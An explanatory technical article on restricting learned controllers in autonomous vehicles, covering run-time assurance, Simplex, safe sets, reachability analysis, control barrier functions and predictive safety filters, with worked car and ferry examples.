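# Safety Filters and Advisory Roles for Learned Components in Autonomous Navigation

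## Why learned controllers are restricted, and the two ways of doing it

A learned controller is a controller whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. A conventional controller follows equations that an engineer chose and can explain. Automated vehicles commonly split navigation into four jobs, which *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) lists as localisation (working out where the vehicle is), perception (working out what surrounds it), planning (choosing a path) and control (turning that path into steering, thrust or braking). A trained component can do any of these jobs, and one neural network can do several at once. For planning and control, engineers often use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts the network to make actions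 with higher numerical rewards more likely. This method can find highly effective controllers for vehicles whose motion is hard to describe with simple equations. Some of those controllers also become unstable and crash, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

A neural network could control a passenger ferry crossing a busy harbour, using radar returns, camera images and the ferry's position to set the rudder angle and engine several times a second. Even if the ferry had made ten thousand crossings without hitting anything, its builders could not predict what the network would do when a rowing boat appeared out of fog just ahead.

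Engineers deal with that ignorance in two main ways. One is to let the network steer through a safety filter, a run-time mechanism that checks each command from another controller and changes or replaces it when safety requires. The other is to give the network an advisory role, so that its output takes effect only if a person or a verified system adopts it. Both reduce the network's control authority, which is the range of commands a component can put into effect without another component or person being able to change them.

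### Why testing alone cannot certify one

In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) puts this at a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours. Regulators allow less harmful failures to happen more often. Under the European conditions for new vertical take-off aircraft, a minor failure may occur once in a thousand flight hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

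Showing by test that a system meets the stricter figure of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three billion hours without such a failure. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate above λ at that confidence level, this chance must fall to 0.05, which happens when T is about 3/λ. A single aircraft flying continuously would need about 340,000 years to complete the test, and ten thousand aircraft would need 34. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the network is retrained.

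The same arithmetic applies to conventional software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that classical statistical methods require impractically large amounts of testing for any life-critical software. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". Engineers get around this problem in conventional flight software by writing down what each part must do, tracing every requirement into the code, reviewing the code and sometimes proving it correct. A learned component has no such written requirements. Its specification, as the National Academies point out, is a set of training examples, and no one can collect an example for every combination of inputs.

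The calculation also assumes that test hours resemble service hours. That assumption is weak for a vehicle in an open environment, where designers cannot list every situation in advance. Engineers try to contain the problem by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system should operate safely, such as a particular harbour by day in winds below a certain strength. Rare situations still occur within any ODD, and training data lack them because dangerous events are costly to collect. Conditions also change after training ends, as new kinds of boat appear or the harbour authority moves a channel. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that road testing to a commonly required standard would take hundreds of millions of miles, largely because of this long tail of rare events.

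Engineers also cannot easily find what the tests missed by inspecting the network. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. It could score well as long as snow appeared with the same animal in the test pictures. A network with millions of numerical parameters has no line of code that mentions snow, so this reliance is hard to find by inspection.

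A learned image classifier with a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is considered excellent. The National Academies contrast this with conventional critical subsystems, whose failure rates are below 10⁻⁹, and call the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose because a vehicle captures the same boat in hundreds of successive frames, so one misread frame need not matter. But the errors are not independent, and a network trained without images of rowing boats may miss one in every frame.

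A mathematical proof about the network itself would make all those hours unnecessary. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, concludes that formal verification gives guarantees but scales badly, and often cannot handle properties such as "there is a pedestrian ahead" that have no mathematical definition. These limits of present tools do not show that a learned controller is unverifiable in principle.

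### The argument in premises

The case for restriction fits in four lines.

1. Nobody can verify the learned controller to the level that the application demands.
2. Engineers can verify a smaller mechanism to that level.
3. The smaller mechanism can prevent every specified harm, whatever the learned controller commands.
4. Therefore the final authority over commands should rest with the smaller mechanism.

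Test records and attempts to verify networks bear on premise 1. Evidence about how engineers check monitors and backups, and what regulators accept as a check, bears on premise 2. Mathematical proofs support premise 3 for a model of the vehicle; experiments, faulty-sensor trials and service records show whether it holds for a real one. Accident reports bear on premise 3 and on the step to the conclusion, which assumes that the mechanism itself does little harm. Studies of human operators matter where a person makes the final decision instead of the mechanism.

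Premise 2 is plausible because the mechanism has a narrower job than the main controller and need not find a fast, comfortable or economical route. Hobbs and colleagues add that verifying it takes no more work as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification each time the controller changes. This avoids a lot of repeated work if the controller is a network that its builders retrain every month. The premise is much weaker for harms that the mechanism needs perception to avoid. Hess and colleagues assume in their analysis that the mechanism has exact information about the vehicle's state and the states to avoid. A ferry's filter can read the depth of water off a chart with simple software, but to avoid a rowing boat it must detect one, and the detector may well be another neural network.

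Premise 3 needs two terms. The constraint set contains the states that break no safety rule at this moment. The safe set contains the states from which some available control keeps the vehicle inside the constraint set for all later time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything but outside the safe set because no braking can prevent the crash. A mechanism that intervenes only when a rule is about to be broken will therefore often intervene too late.

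The word "specified" in premise 3 also matters. If designers cannot list every dangerous situation for testing, they cannot list them all for the filter either, so the open environment that supports premise 1 weakens premise 3. Physical damage weakens it too. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a vehicle responds to its controls, after which the original backup design may no longer work. For example, a ferry with a bent rudder may not respond to steering as the backup design assumes.

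Some numbers show how the burden moves from the controller to the mechanism. Hess and colleagues write the rate of harm as a product:

rate of harm = (rate of hazardous behaviour) × (probability that it leads to a critical event) × (probability that nothing brings the event under control) × (probability that severe harm follows)

A safety filter lowers the third factor. Suppose the ferry's network issues a hazardous command once in a hundred hours, and that the second and fourth factors are both 1, the worst case. To meet aviation's 10⁻⁹, the filter may then fail in only one case in ten million. If better training cuts hazardous commands to one in ten thousand hours, the filter may fail in one case in a hundred thousand. The network's quality therefore still matters. This fits the caution from Hobbs and colleagues that such mechanisms do not replace having some confidence in the main controller.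 The third factor is also a conditional probability, the chance that the filter fails once the network has issued a hazardous command. If one blocked radar misleads both the network and the filter, that probability may be close to 1, even if the filter looks reliable in ordinary conditions.

### A ladder of control authority

The same network can sit at any of five levels on the ferry.

| Level | What the network does | What stands between the network and the rudder |
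|---|---|---|
| Advice to a person | Shows a heading and a speed on the bridge display | The master, who steers |
| Advice to verified software | Proposes a track across the harbour | A conventional planner, which adopts the track only if it passes checks against the chart and radar |
| Commands through a filter | Sets rudder and engine | A filter that changes an unsafe command by as little as safety allows |
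| Commands with a switchable backup | Sets rudder and engine | A monitor that can hand control to a simpler controller, which stops the ferry and holds position |
| Unrestricted command | Sets rudder and engine | Nothing |

The backup controller in the fourth row is a simpler, verified controller that takes over when the learned controller's command is rejected. On the ferry, it aims for a minimal risk condition, the state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. For a car, this might be a stop at the roadside. A monitor with a backup is also a safety filter in the broad sense, and Hess and colleagues treat it as the basic type. It has its own row because it replaces the network's command entirely, whereas a correcting filter adjusts it.

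The order of those two rows is debatable. With a backup, the network keeps full authority until the switch and then has none, whereas a correcting filter may slightly reduce many commands. The difference between the second and third rows is larger because the default changes: advice has no effect until someone or something adopts it, while a command takes effect unless something stops it. If the checking software on the ferry freezes, an advisory network doesn't steer, but a commanding network may keep steering unchecked unless the designers have arranged for its commands to stop too.

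Aviation has long used several of these levels for components that were not trained on data. An F-16's voice warnings, for example, are advice to the pilot. In a May 2016 incident that Hobbs and colleagues recount, the warnings sounded after a student pilot had lost consciousness in a hard turn, and a separate automatic system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a flight guidance system that is too complex to certify above Level C, a middle grade of the software standard DO-178B, but still steers an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest. Its example of a backup is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal controller should stay within the range of flight that a secondary controller, based on the 747's older control laws, can keep stable.

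Sha also counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. If he is right, the master on the ferry's bridge is not the "smaller mechanism" of premise 2, and giving a person the final decision needs another justification. One possible justification is that people and networks fail on different occasions, so each can catch some of the other's errors. Whether people do catch the network's errors depends on how they respond to its advice.

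### From Simplex to run-time assurance

One way of surrounding untrusted software with trusted software began as a means of safely upgrading feedback control and radar systems while they ran. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) illustrates the need for it with a factory whose line manager refused a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had stopped production and lost the company thousands of dollars. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote did not help, because the old version always outvoted the new one unless most copies were upgraded, and then any bug in the new version would pass the vote too.

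Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, let new software run the plant while trusted software monitored the plant's state and could take control. The two programs only had to keep the plant within the same limits, not produce the same output. The team demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it, and invited the audience to insert bugs into the controller while it ran. They reported that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. A pendulum is an easy case for premise 3, since it has one obvious way to fail and a state that sensors can measure directly.

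In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha published the general principle in 2001 as "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a 2008 dissertation under Sha, Crenshaw summarised it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

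Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast, unverified program may rearrange a list but may not add, delete or alter any item. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program runs out of time, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct. Steering a ferry is harder, because a bad turn cannot be undone and often no one can tell whether a single rudder command is correct. Sha therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover from the state that follows the command.

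Aerospace engineers call the wider family run-time assurance (RTA). RTA uses verified monitors and backups to bound an unverified function during operation. That function may be an advanced autopilot, a neural network or a human pilot, since RTA does not depend on how the commands are produced. Hobbs and colleagues, who advocate the approach, say it is becoming the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems.

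### The case for fewer restrictions

An alternative to restricting the learned controller is to improve it. The National Academies conclude that designers must rework learned components so that they hold verified levels of accuracy throughout their operating domain, including in rare cases, where ordinary training gives up accuracy to do better on common ones. If designers succeed, premise 1 is false and the argument no longer holds. Sha and colleagues, who invented Simplex, already expected engineers to remove some of the run-time checks as the risk of a new component fell.

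Statistical evidence is also stronger than it looks when judged against aviation's target. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand hours takes about three thousand hours without a failure. A few prototypes cannot practically cover hundreds of millions of miles, but ten thousand cars that each drive a hundred miles a day cover the first hundred million in 100 days. However, those cars carry passengers before the evidence exists, and their record applies to a retrained network only if someone can show that the new network behaves like the old one.

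Restricting a learned controller also creates safety problems. Hess and colleagues point out that engineers often cannot compute the full safe set and must use a smaller one, so the filter intervenes more often than necessary. If the network keeps steering toward the boundary of that set, control can switch rapidly between the network and the backup controller, which is called chattering. The substitute command can itself be dangerous. For example, a backup controller working as designed could stop a ferry directly in front of a container ship.

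A filter directly affects safety only when it intervenes. Suppose it stops nine in ten of the network's dangerous commands but causes one accident per million hours by intervening needlessly. If the network alone would cause an accident every ten thousand hours, the filter prevents ninety accidents per million hours and causes one. If the network alone would cause an accident every ten million hours, the same filter causes about eleven times as many accidents as it prevents. An operator who wanted to remove the filter for this reason would first have to show that the network is that safe, which would take thirty million hours without an accident if done by testing alone.

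## Safe sets and switching to a backup controller

To build a safety filter, engineers need to know which states the vehicle can still avoid an accident from. For a car driving straight at a wall, they can calculate this with high-school physics.

### Allowed states and safe states

The car's state consists of its distance from the wall, d, and its speed towards the wall, v. The only rule is that the car must not hit the wall, so the constraint set contains every state in which d is at least zero. If there are more rules, engineers write each one as a function of the state that turns negative when the vehicle breaks the rule. The constraint set then contains the states in which none of these functions is negative.

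Suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v then takes v²/(2 × 5), or v²/10, metres. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop, so at 12 m from the wall it has 2 m to spare. At 9 m and the same speed, it has not yet hit the wall, but the brakes can no longer stop it in time.

Control theorists make this precise with invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a vehicle that starts in the set never leaves it. A set is control invariant if, from each of its states, some control within the vehicle's physical limits keeps the vehicle in the set forever. The set of states with d ≥ v²/10 is forward invariant under a controller that always brakes fully, but not under one that always accelerates. It is control invariant because the brakes are available whichever controller is in use.

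The viability kernel is the largest control invariant set inside the constraint set. No controller can keep a vehicle safe if it starts outside the kernel, so no safe set can be larger. For the car, the kernel consists of the states with d ≥ v²/10, plus those in which the car is backing away from the wall. Engineers also use "safe set" for a smaller invariant set inside the kernel, which is often all they can compute.

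A safe set is easy to find if its size doesn't matter, but it is harder to find one large enough for the vehicle to do its job. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, point out that a robot standing still, clear of every obstacle, can stay safe by never moving, but that some customers would be dissatisfied with it.

The kernel can also be much smaller than the set of states the rules allow. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a rod balanced upright on a motor, 1 m long and with a mass of 2 kg. The rules let it lean up to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) either way. The motor can apply a torque of at most 3 newton-metres, but gravity pulls on the leaning rod with a torque of about 20 × sin(lean), which exceeds 3 once the lean passes 0.15 radians. A rod at rest at 0.2 radians is therefore within the allowed range, but the motor cannot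 stop it from falling.

Nagumo's theorem (1942) gives a way to check whether a set is forward invariant by examining only its edge. Let h be a smooth function of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside, with a slope that is never zero on the edge. The set is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point of the edge. For the car, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/10. Under full braking, d and v²/10 both shrink at v metres per second, so h stays constant and the set is forward invariant.

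### How the switching filter works

The check at the edge assumes that the controller can react at every instant. A digital controller updates its command at fixed intervals, and between two updates the car could cross the edge. Nagumo's theorem has no general counterpart for systems that move in steps. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe a filter that tests the state the vehicle would reach next. It is a form of the Simplex architecture, with a precise rule for when to switch:

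1. Read the vehicle's state and the learned controller's command.
2. Use a model of the vehicle to predict its state one interval later if it carries out that command.
3. Test whether the predicted state lies in the safe set.
4. If it does, pass the command unchanged. If it doesn't, discard the command and send the backup controller's command instead.

The backup controller must make the safe set forward invariant, meaning that a car that starts in the set stays in it under that controller. As long as the car is in the set now, the filter always has a safe command to fall back on.

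Suppose the car starts 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and its learned controller keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s² towards the wall. The filter checks a new command every 0.1 s. If the car is moving at v m/s when an interval begins, it covers 0.1v + ½ × 2 × 0.1² metres in that interval and gains 0.2 m/s.

| Predicted state | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
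| Start | 12.00 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.00 m | In the safe set |
| After the first command | 10.99 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.40 m | Command passes |
| After the second command | 9.96 m | 10.4 m/s | 10.82 m | Command rejected |

The car never reaches the state in the last row because the filter rejects the second command. At that point, the car is 10.99 m from the wall and moving at 10.2 m/s. The backup controller then brakes at 5 m/s², and the car stops after about two seconds, 0.59 m short of the wall.

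Most of that gap comes from the length of the interval between checks. Each accepted command uses about 1.4 m of spare distance at this speed, so the filter could not accept another with only 0.59 m left. With checks every 0.01 s, each command would use about 14 cm, and the car would stop less than 15 cm from the wall.

Switching to the backup also brakes the car harder than necessary at that moment. Slowing at 3 m/s² for the next interval would have left 9.99 m, and the car would have needed only 9.80 m to stop. A switching filter can't make such partial corrections because it can only choose between the learned controller's command and the backup's.

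### Storing the safe set or simulating the backup

The car's filter has an explicit safe set, meaning that engineers worked out a formula for it in advance, so testing a state takes almost no computing time. But for complicated vehicles, the known methods often produce formulas that cover only a small part of the kernel. Wabersich and colleagues designed a standard stabilising controller for their rod and found a set that is forward invariant under it. Based on their published numbers, this set covers about 17 percent of the constraint set. The resulting filter kept the rod within its limits, but it intervened a lot during the six seconds when the test signal pushed the rod back and forth at full torque.

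An implicit safe set can be used without a formula for its boundary. The filter simulates the backup controller from the predicted state and accepts the command if the simulated vehicle breaks no rule on the way and ends in the backup set, a small set already known to be safe. For the car, the backup set consists of the states in which it stands still in front of the wall. The filter predicts the effect of the next command, simulates full braking from there and checks whether the car stops in time. This gives the same answers as the formula, apart from small errors in the simulation.

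Not every vehicle can simply stop. Hobbs and colleagues list circling patterns as backup sets for fixed-wing aircraft, and safe orbits for spacecraft.

If the simulation is too short, the filter rejects safe commands. For example, braking from 10 m/s takes two seconds. If the filter simulated only one second, the car would still be moving at 5 m/s at the end, and the filter would reject the command even with the wall a kilometre away. A longer simulation lets the filter certify more states, but it takes more computing and magnifies small errors in the model. Engineers can shorten the simulation by finding a larger backup set in advance. The simulation also checks only separate moments, so it doesn't prove that the vehicle obeys the rules between them. Engineers can address this by using shorter steps or by tightening the rules slightly inside the simulation.

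Simulation adapts to new surroundings more easily than a precomputed set does. If the wall moves, engineers need to change only one number in the simulation, but they may have to compute the set again. Hsu and colleagues extend the idea to a robot exploring a place it has no map of. The filter treats unexplored space as occupied and rejects any command that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space it has already seen. A ferry in fog could apply the same rule by staying slow enough to stop within the water its radar has cleared. The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles, so it would not hold if a rowing boat entered the cleared water while the ferry was braking.

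Simulation also changes what engineers have to verify. If the backup controller fails to produce a new safe plan, the filter can reject the command and keep the vehicle on the last plan that passed. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the backup controller therefore needs no verification and could even be a neural network. Engineers still have to verify the backup set and the software that checks the plans. For vehicles with complicated emergency manoeuvres, this makes it more plausible to claim that engineers can verify the smaller mechanism, as long as they can trust the simulation.

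### When the learned controller gets control back

After the backup takes over, the filter needs a rule for ending the intervention. An unlatched filter repeats its usual test at every interval and returns control as soon as the learned controller's command passes. A latched filter keeps the backup in charge until a separate release condition holds, such as the end of a fixed time, a particular vehicle state or a manual reset.

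The braking car stops 0.59 m short of the wall only if its filter is latched. During full braking, the spare distance stays at 0.59 m while the speed falls, and a burst of acceleration uses up less of it at lower speed. After 1.3 seconds of braking, the car has slowed to 3.7 m/s, and another burst would leave it 5 cm more than it needs to stop. An unlatched filter would therefore pass the command, then brake again and stop the car about 5 cm from the wall. The filter would then allow the learned controller three more short bursts, leaving the car about 1 cm away. In the model the car never touches the wall, but a 2 cm error in the measured distance would be enough to cause a collision.

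Latching helps only if the release condition is good. If the filter released the car whenever it stopped, the learned controller would accelerate towards the wall again from 0.59 m away. Releasing the car only for a command to reverse, or after a person has checked it, would prevent this. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is latched and holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft's course is clear of the ground.

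The minimum time the backup controller runs also affects how smoothly the vehicle moves. In theory, a filter that switches exactly at the edge of the safe set could switch infinitely often in a finite time. Wabersich and colleagues prevent this by running the rod's backup controller for at least 0.01 s each time. That minimum was short enough that the motor command still chattered, which can wear out machinery. Longer minimums reduce chattering but leave less time for the learned controller to run.

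### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability numerically computes the whole viability kernel when engineers cannot derive it by hand. It also accounts for disturbances, such as gusts of wind or slopes in the road, as long as engineers can state limits on their size.

The method treats driving safely as a game. One player chooses the vehicle's commands and tries to keep it out of failure states. An imaginary opponent chooses the disturbances, within the stated limits, and tries to force the vehicle into one. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied such games in the 1950s and 1960s, using examples in which a pursuer chases an evader. He showed that a yes-or-no question (does the pursuer catch the evader?) can be replaced by a numerical one (how close does the pursuer get?), and that the best strategies for the numerical game are also best for the original.

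For a vehicle, that number is the value function, V(x). It gives the smallest safety margin the vehicle will ever have after starting in state x, if both players play as well as possible. Let g(x) be the margin now, which for the car is its distance from the wall. Let f(x, u, w) be the next state after command u and disturbance w. A computer starts at some final step H, where V is simply g, and works backwards:

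V_k(x) = min { g(x), max over u of [ min over w of V_{k+1}( f(x, u, w) ) ] }

The inner minimum finds the worst disturbance for each command, and the maximum then finds the best command. The outer minimum ensures that a good future can't make up for a crash now. The values typically stop changing after finitely many steps backward in time. The viability kernel is the set of states where the final V is zero or more.

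Without disturbances, the value function of a car approaching the wall is its spare distance, d − v²/10. It is 2.00 m at the start, 0.59 m after the first command and −0.86 m after the second. If a wet or sloping road can reduce braking by up to 1 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s can take up to 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m, so the car is already outside the kernel when it is 12 m from the wall. No filter could guarantee its safety from there, although the car could still stop in time on a dry, level road.

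The value function can also be used to filter the learned controller's commands. For each command, the filter finds the lowest V that any permitted disturbance could produce at the next step. If this value is zero or more, the filter passes the command. Otherwise, it applies the command that makes this lowest value as high as possible. Engineers call this the least restrictive filter because it rejects a command only if some permitted disturbance could then make failure unavoidable, and any filter that passed such a command would lose the safety guarantee.

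In practice, engineers leave a small buffer because the computed values contain numerical errors. Wabersich and colleagues required V to be at least 0.02 for their rod. The safe set was still larger than the one they had derived from the stabilising controller, and the filter intervened less often and chattered less.

Planning for the worst disturbance can make a vehicle very cautious, especially if the disturbance includes the behaviour of other road users. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the motorway exit because they couldn't find a provably safe merge. Designers can instead give each disturbance a probability and require only that the total chance of failure stay below a set limit, but the filter may then offer no protection in a rare situation.

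### Why the computation grows so quickly

The computer usually stores V on a grid with a point for each combination of state variable values. The rod has two state variables, its angle and its speed of rotation. Wabersich and colleagues used 101 values for one and 201 for the other, which gives 20,301 grid points, and the computation took about a minute on a standard laptop.

Each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 100 values per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and six need a trillion. At the laptop's rate, a trillion points would take over ninety years, even if each point needed no more work than before. A drone that can move and turn in every direction has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, so its grid would have 10²⁴ points.

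Hsu and colleagues put the method's practical limit at about six continuous variables. In 2026, Hess and colleagues still called it intractable for high-dimensional systems. Within that limit, it can handle demanding manoeuvres. Wabersich and colleagues describe a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that performs a backflip, falling freely with its motors off for part of the manoeuvre. Its engineers used reachable sets to verify that it would recover without dropping below a minimum altitude.

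To get past the limit, researchers can split a vehicle into parts with fewer variables each, start the computation from an earlier solution, or use finer grids only where they matter. They can also train a neural network to approximate V, which handles more variables, but Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter relying on such a network comes with no guarantee. The filter would depend on another unverified learned component. One solution is to use the trained network only as a backup controller and check each of its plans by simulation.

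These difficulties weaken the premise that the safety mechanism is much easier to verify than the controller it supervises. Hess and colleagues say that certifying a safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller, depending on the vehicle and the uncertainty in its model.

### Shielding when the states can be counted

If a system has a finite number of states and actions, a computer can find the viability kernel exactly. It starts with all the states that break no rule. It then deletes any state from which every available action could lead to a forbidden or deleted state, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete.

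Suppose a car moves along a row of squares towards a wall. On each turn it changes its speed by at most one, up to a maximum of three, and then moves that many squares. The first round deletes speed 3 with one square left, because the car would crash even if it slowed to 2. It also deletes speeds 2 and 3 with no squares left. The second round deletes speed 3 with two squares left, because slowing to 2 would bring the car to the wall at speed 2, which the first round deleted. The third round deletes nothing. The car therefore needs at least three free squares at speed 3 and at least one at speed 2.

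A filter built this way, called a shield, allows only actions that keep the system among the remaining states. Shields are especially useful during reinforcement learning, because the algorithm can explore without crashing a real robot. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers often use "shield" for any run-time assurance during training. Hsu and colleagues describe "model predictive shielding", a switching filter that simulates its backup and doesn't need a finite number of states. Shields that do need a finite number are still hard to apply to large systems, because each extra variable multiplies the number of states.

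### What the invariance theorem proves

Hsu and colleagues state a general theorem that covers the filters above. For a switching filter, it rests on three conditions:

- When the vehicle starts, the backup controller can keep it out of every failure state for all later time, whatever permitted disturbances occur.
- The filter passes a command only if the backup controller could still do this from every state that might follow.
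- Whenever the filter rejects a command, it applies the backup controller's command instead.

If all three hold, the vehicle never enters a failure state, whatever the learned controller commands.

The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe from its present state. The filter passes the learned controller's command only after checking that the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from the next state. If the filter applies the backup's command instead, the backup can also keep the vehicle safe from the next state, because it is continuing a course of action that was safe for all later time. The vehicle therefore always stays in states from which the backup can keep it safe, even if it never uses the backup.

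This proof does not depend on how the learned controller chose its command, so the theorem holds equally for a well-trained network, a network with corrupted parameters, a network that engineers retrain every night, and a program that picks commands at random. This is the strongest support for the claim that a small mechanism can prevent every specified harm, whatever the learned controller commands.

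The theorem covers only the failure states that engineers have specified and disturbances within the limits they have set. It also requires the filter's model and its measurements of the vehicle to be accurate within those limits. It does not apply if the vehicle starts outside the safe set, as the car 12 m from the wall on a wet road does. It also does not guarantee that the vehicle will make progress, since a filter that kept a ferry tied to the quay by rejecting every command would satisfy all three conditions.

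## Filters that correct commands instead of replacing them

A switching filter discards the learned controller's whole command even when a small change would make it safe. Engineers have two main ways to make partial corrections. A control barrier function limits how fast the vehicle may use up its safety margin. A predictive safety filter works out a complete escape plan before it releases each command.

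### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Nagumo's theorem restricts the vehicle only at the edge of the safe set, where the margin h is zero. A control barrier function (CBF) extends the restriction to the inside of the set. At every state there, the filter requires

ḣ ≥ −γh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ (gamma) is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The margin may therefore fall no faster than γ times its present value. At the edge, this means that the margin may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. A function h counts as a CBF only if, at every state in the set, some command within the vehicle's physical limits satisfies the inequality.

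A margin h that obeys this rule can keep shrinking but never reaches zero, because after t seconds it is at least h(0) × e^(−γt). If the car starts with 2 m to spare and γ is 1 per second, it must still have at least 74 cm after one second. If γ is 7 per second, it could have less than 2 mm left.

For the car, h = d − v²/(2a), where a is the strongest braking available, 5 m/s². Let u be the commanded acceleration towards the wall, so that braking is negative. The distance d shrinks at v metres per second, and v changes at u, which gives

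ḣ = −v − (v/a)u = −v(1 + u/a)

Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives the largest acceleration the filter allows:

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

Full braking makes ḣ zero, so it satisfies the condition wherever h is zero or more. The car's h is therefore a valid CBF for any positive γ.

### Picking the closest allowed command

Many commands usually satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's request, u_req, by solving a small optimisation problem at every step:

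minimise ½‖u − u_req‖², subject to ḣ ≥ −γh and the limits of the actuators

In many vehicles, the command u enters the equations of motion linearly, so ḣ is also linear in u. The condition then places the allowed commands on one side of a flat boundary. Minimising a squared distance under linear limits is called a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one quickly. For the car, which has only one command, the answer is the smaller of the request and the bound.

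With two commands, the filter can divide the correction between them. Suppose a ferry is approaching a moored barge and the filter's condition is 3b + 4r ≥ 10, where b is extra reverse thrust and r is extra rudder, each in suitable units. If the network outputs zero for both and the engineer weights squared changes in thrust and rudder equally, the closest allowed command is b = 1.2 and r = 1.6. If the engineer instead weights squared changes in rudder ten times as heavily, the filter uses mostly thrust.

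According to Wabersich and colleagues, an earlier form of the method was unsuitable as a filter because its fixed controller structure could not accommodate a requested command. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the quadratic program on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with actuator limits.

### How γ divides the authority

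The learned controller gradually loses authority as the car nears the wall. The table gives the largest acceleration allowed at 10 m/s, in m/s².

| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | γ = 1 per second | γ = 5 per second | γ = 7 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | +20 | +30 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 | +7.5 | +12.5 |
| 12 m | 2 m | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| 11 m | 1 m | −4.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

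At 12 m, the learned controller requests +2 m/s². With γ = 7 the filter passes the request, with γ = 5 it makes the car coast, and with γ = 1 it brakes at four-fifths of full strength. All three filters protect the same safe set, and the invariance proof covers them all if the filter can react continuously. The proof is therefore no basis for choosing among these values of γ, even though the choice determines how much authority the learned controller keeps.

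A filter with a low γ also overrides controllers that would have behaved safely. Suppose a learned controller coasts at 10 m/s and always brakes fully 11 m from the wall, which would stop the car 1 m short of it. The filter starts braking at 20 m with γ = 1, at 12 m with γ = 5 and at about 11.4 m with γ = 7. It cannot account for the controller's later braking because it uses only the present command. But a low γ also makes braking gentler and leaves more room for errors. Wabersich and colleagues chose a γ of 0.2 per second for their balanced rod, so the rod's margin takes at least three and a half seconds to halve.

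A digital filter can fail if γ is too high, because the inequality limits the rate of change at one instant but the car holds each command for 0.1 s. With γ = 12, the filter allows the first request for +2 m/s², which leaves the car with 0.59 m to spare at 10.2 m/s. The filter then limits acceleration to about −1.6 m/s², and after 0.1 s of that braking the car is 11 cm short of the distance it needs to stop.

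Engineers can avoid this by applying the condition to the predicted next state and requiring h there to be at least a fixed fraction β of its present value, with β between 0 and 1. *From Learning to Safety* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines CBFs this way, with the sign reversed. β now sets how early the filter intervenes. However, the next value of h is often nonlinear in the command, so the filter may have to solve a harder problem than a quadratic program.

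### Planning a way out before each command

A predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of commands that would bring the vehicle to a state that engineers already know to be safe, so it doesn't need a formula for a large safe set. Simulating a backup controller is similar but tests only one fixed manoeuvre, whereas a predictive filter can choose every command in the plan, including the first.

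Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, give the filter a planning horizon of N steps and a terminal safe set, in which a known controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on. At each step, the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u_req − u₀‖ over all plans u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1), subject to

- x₀ being the vehicle's present state, and each later state following from the model, x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i);
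- every planned state lying in the constraint set and every command within the actuator limits;
- the final state x_N lying in the terminal safe set.

The filter applies only u₀, then plans again from the new state. If some valid plan begins with the learned controller's command, the filter passes that command unchanged. The vehicle need not ever enter the terminal set, as long as it can always reach it.

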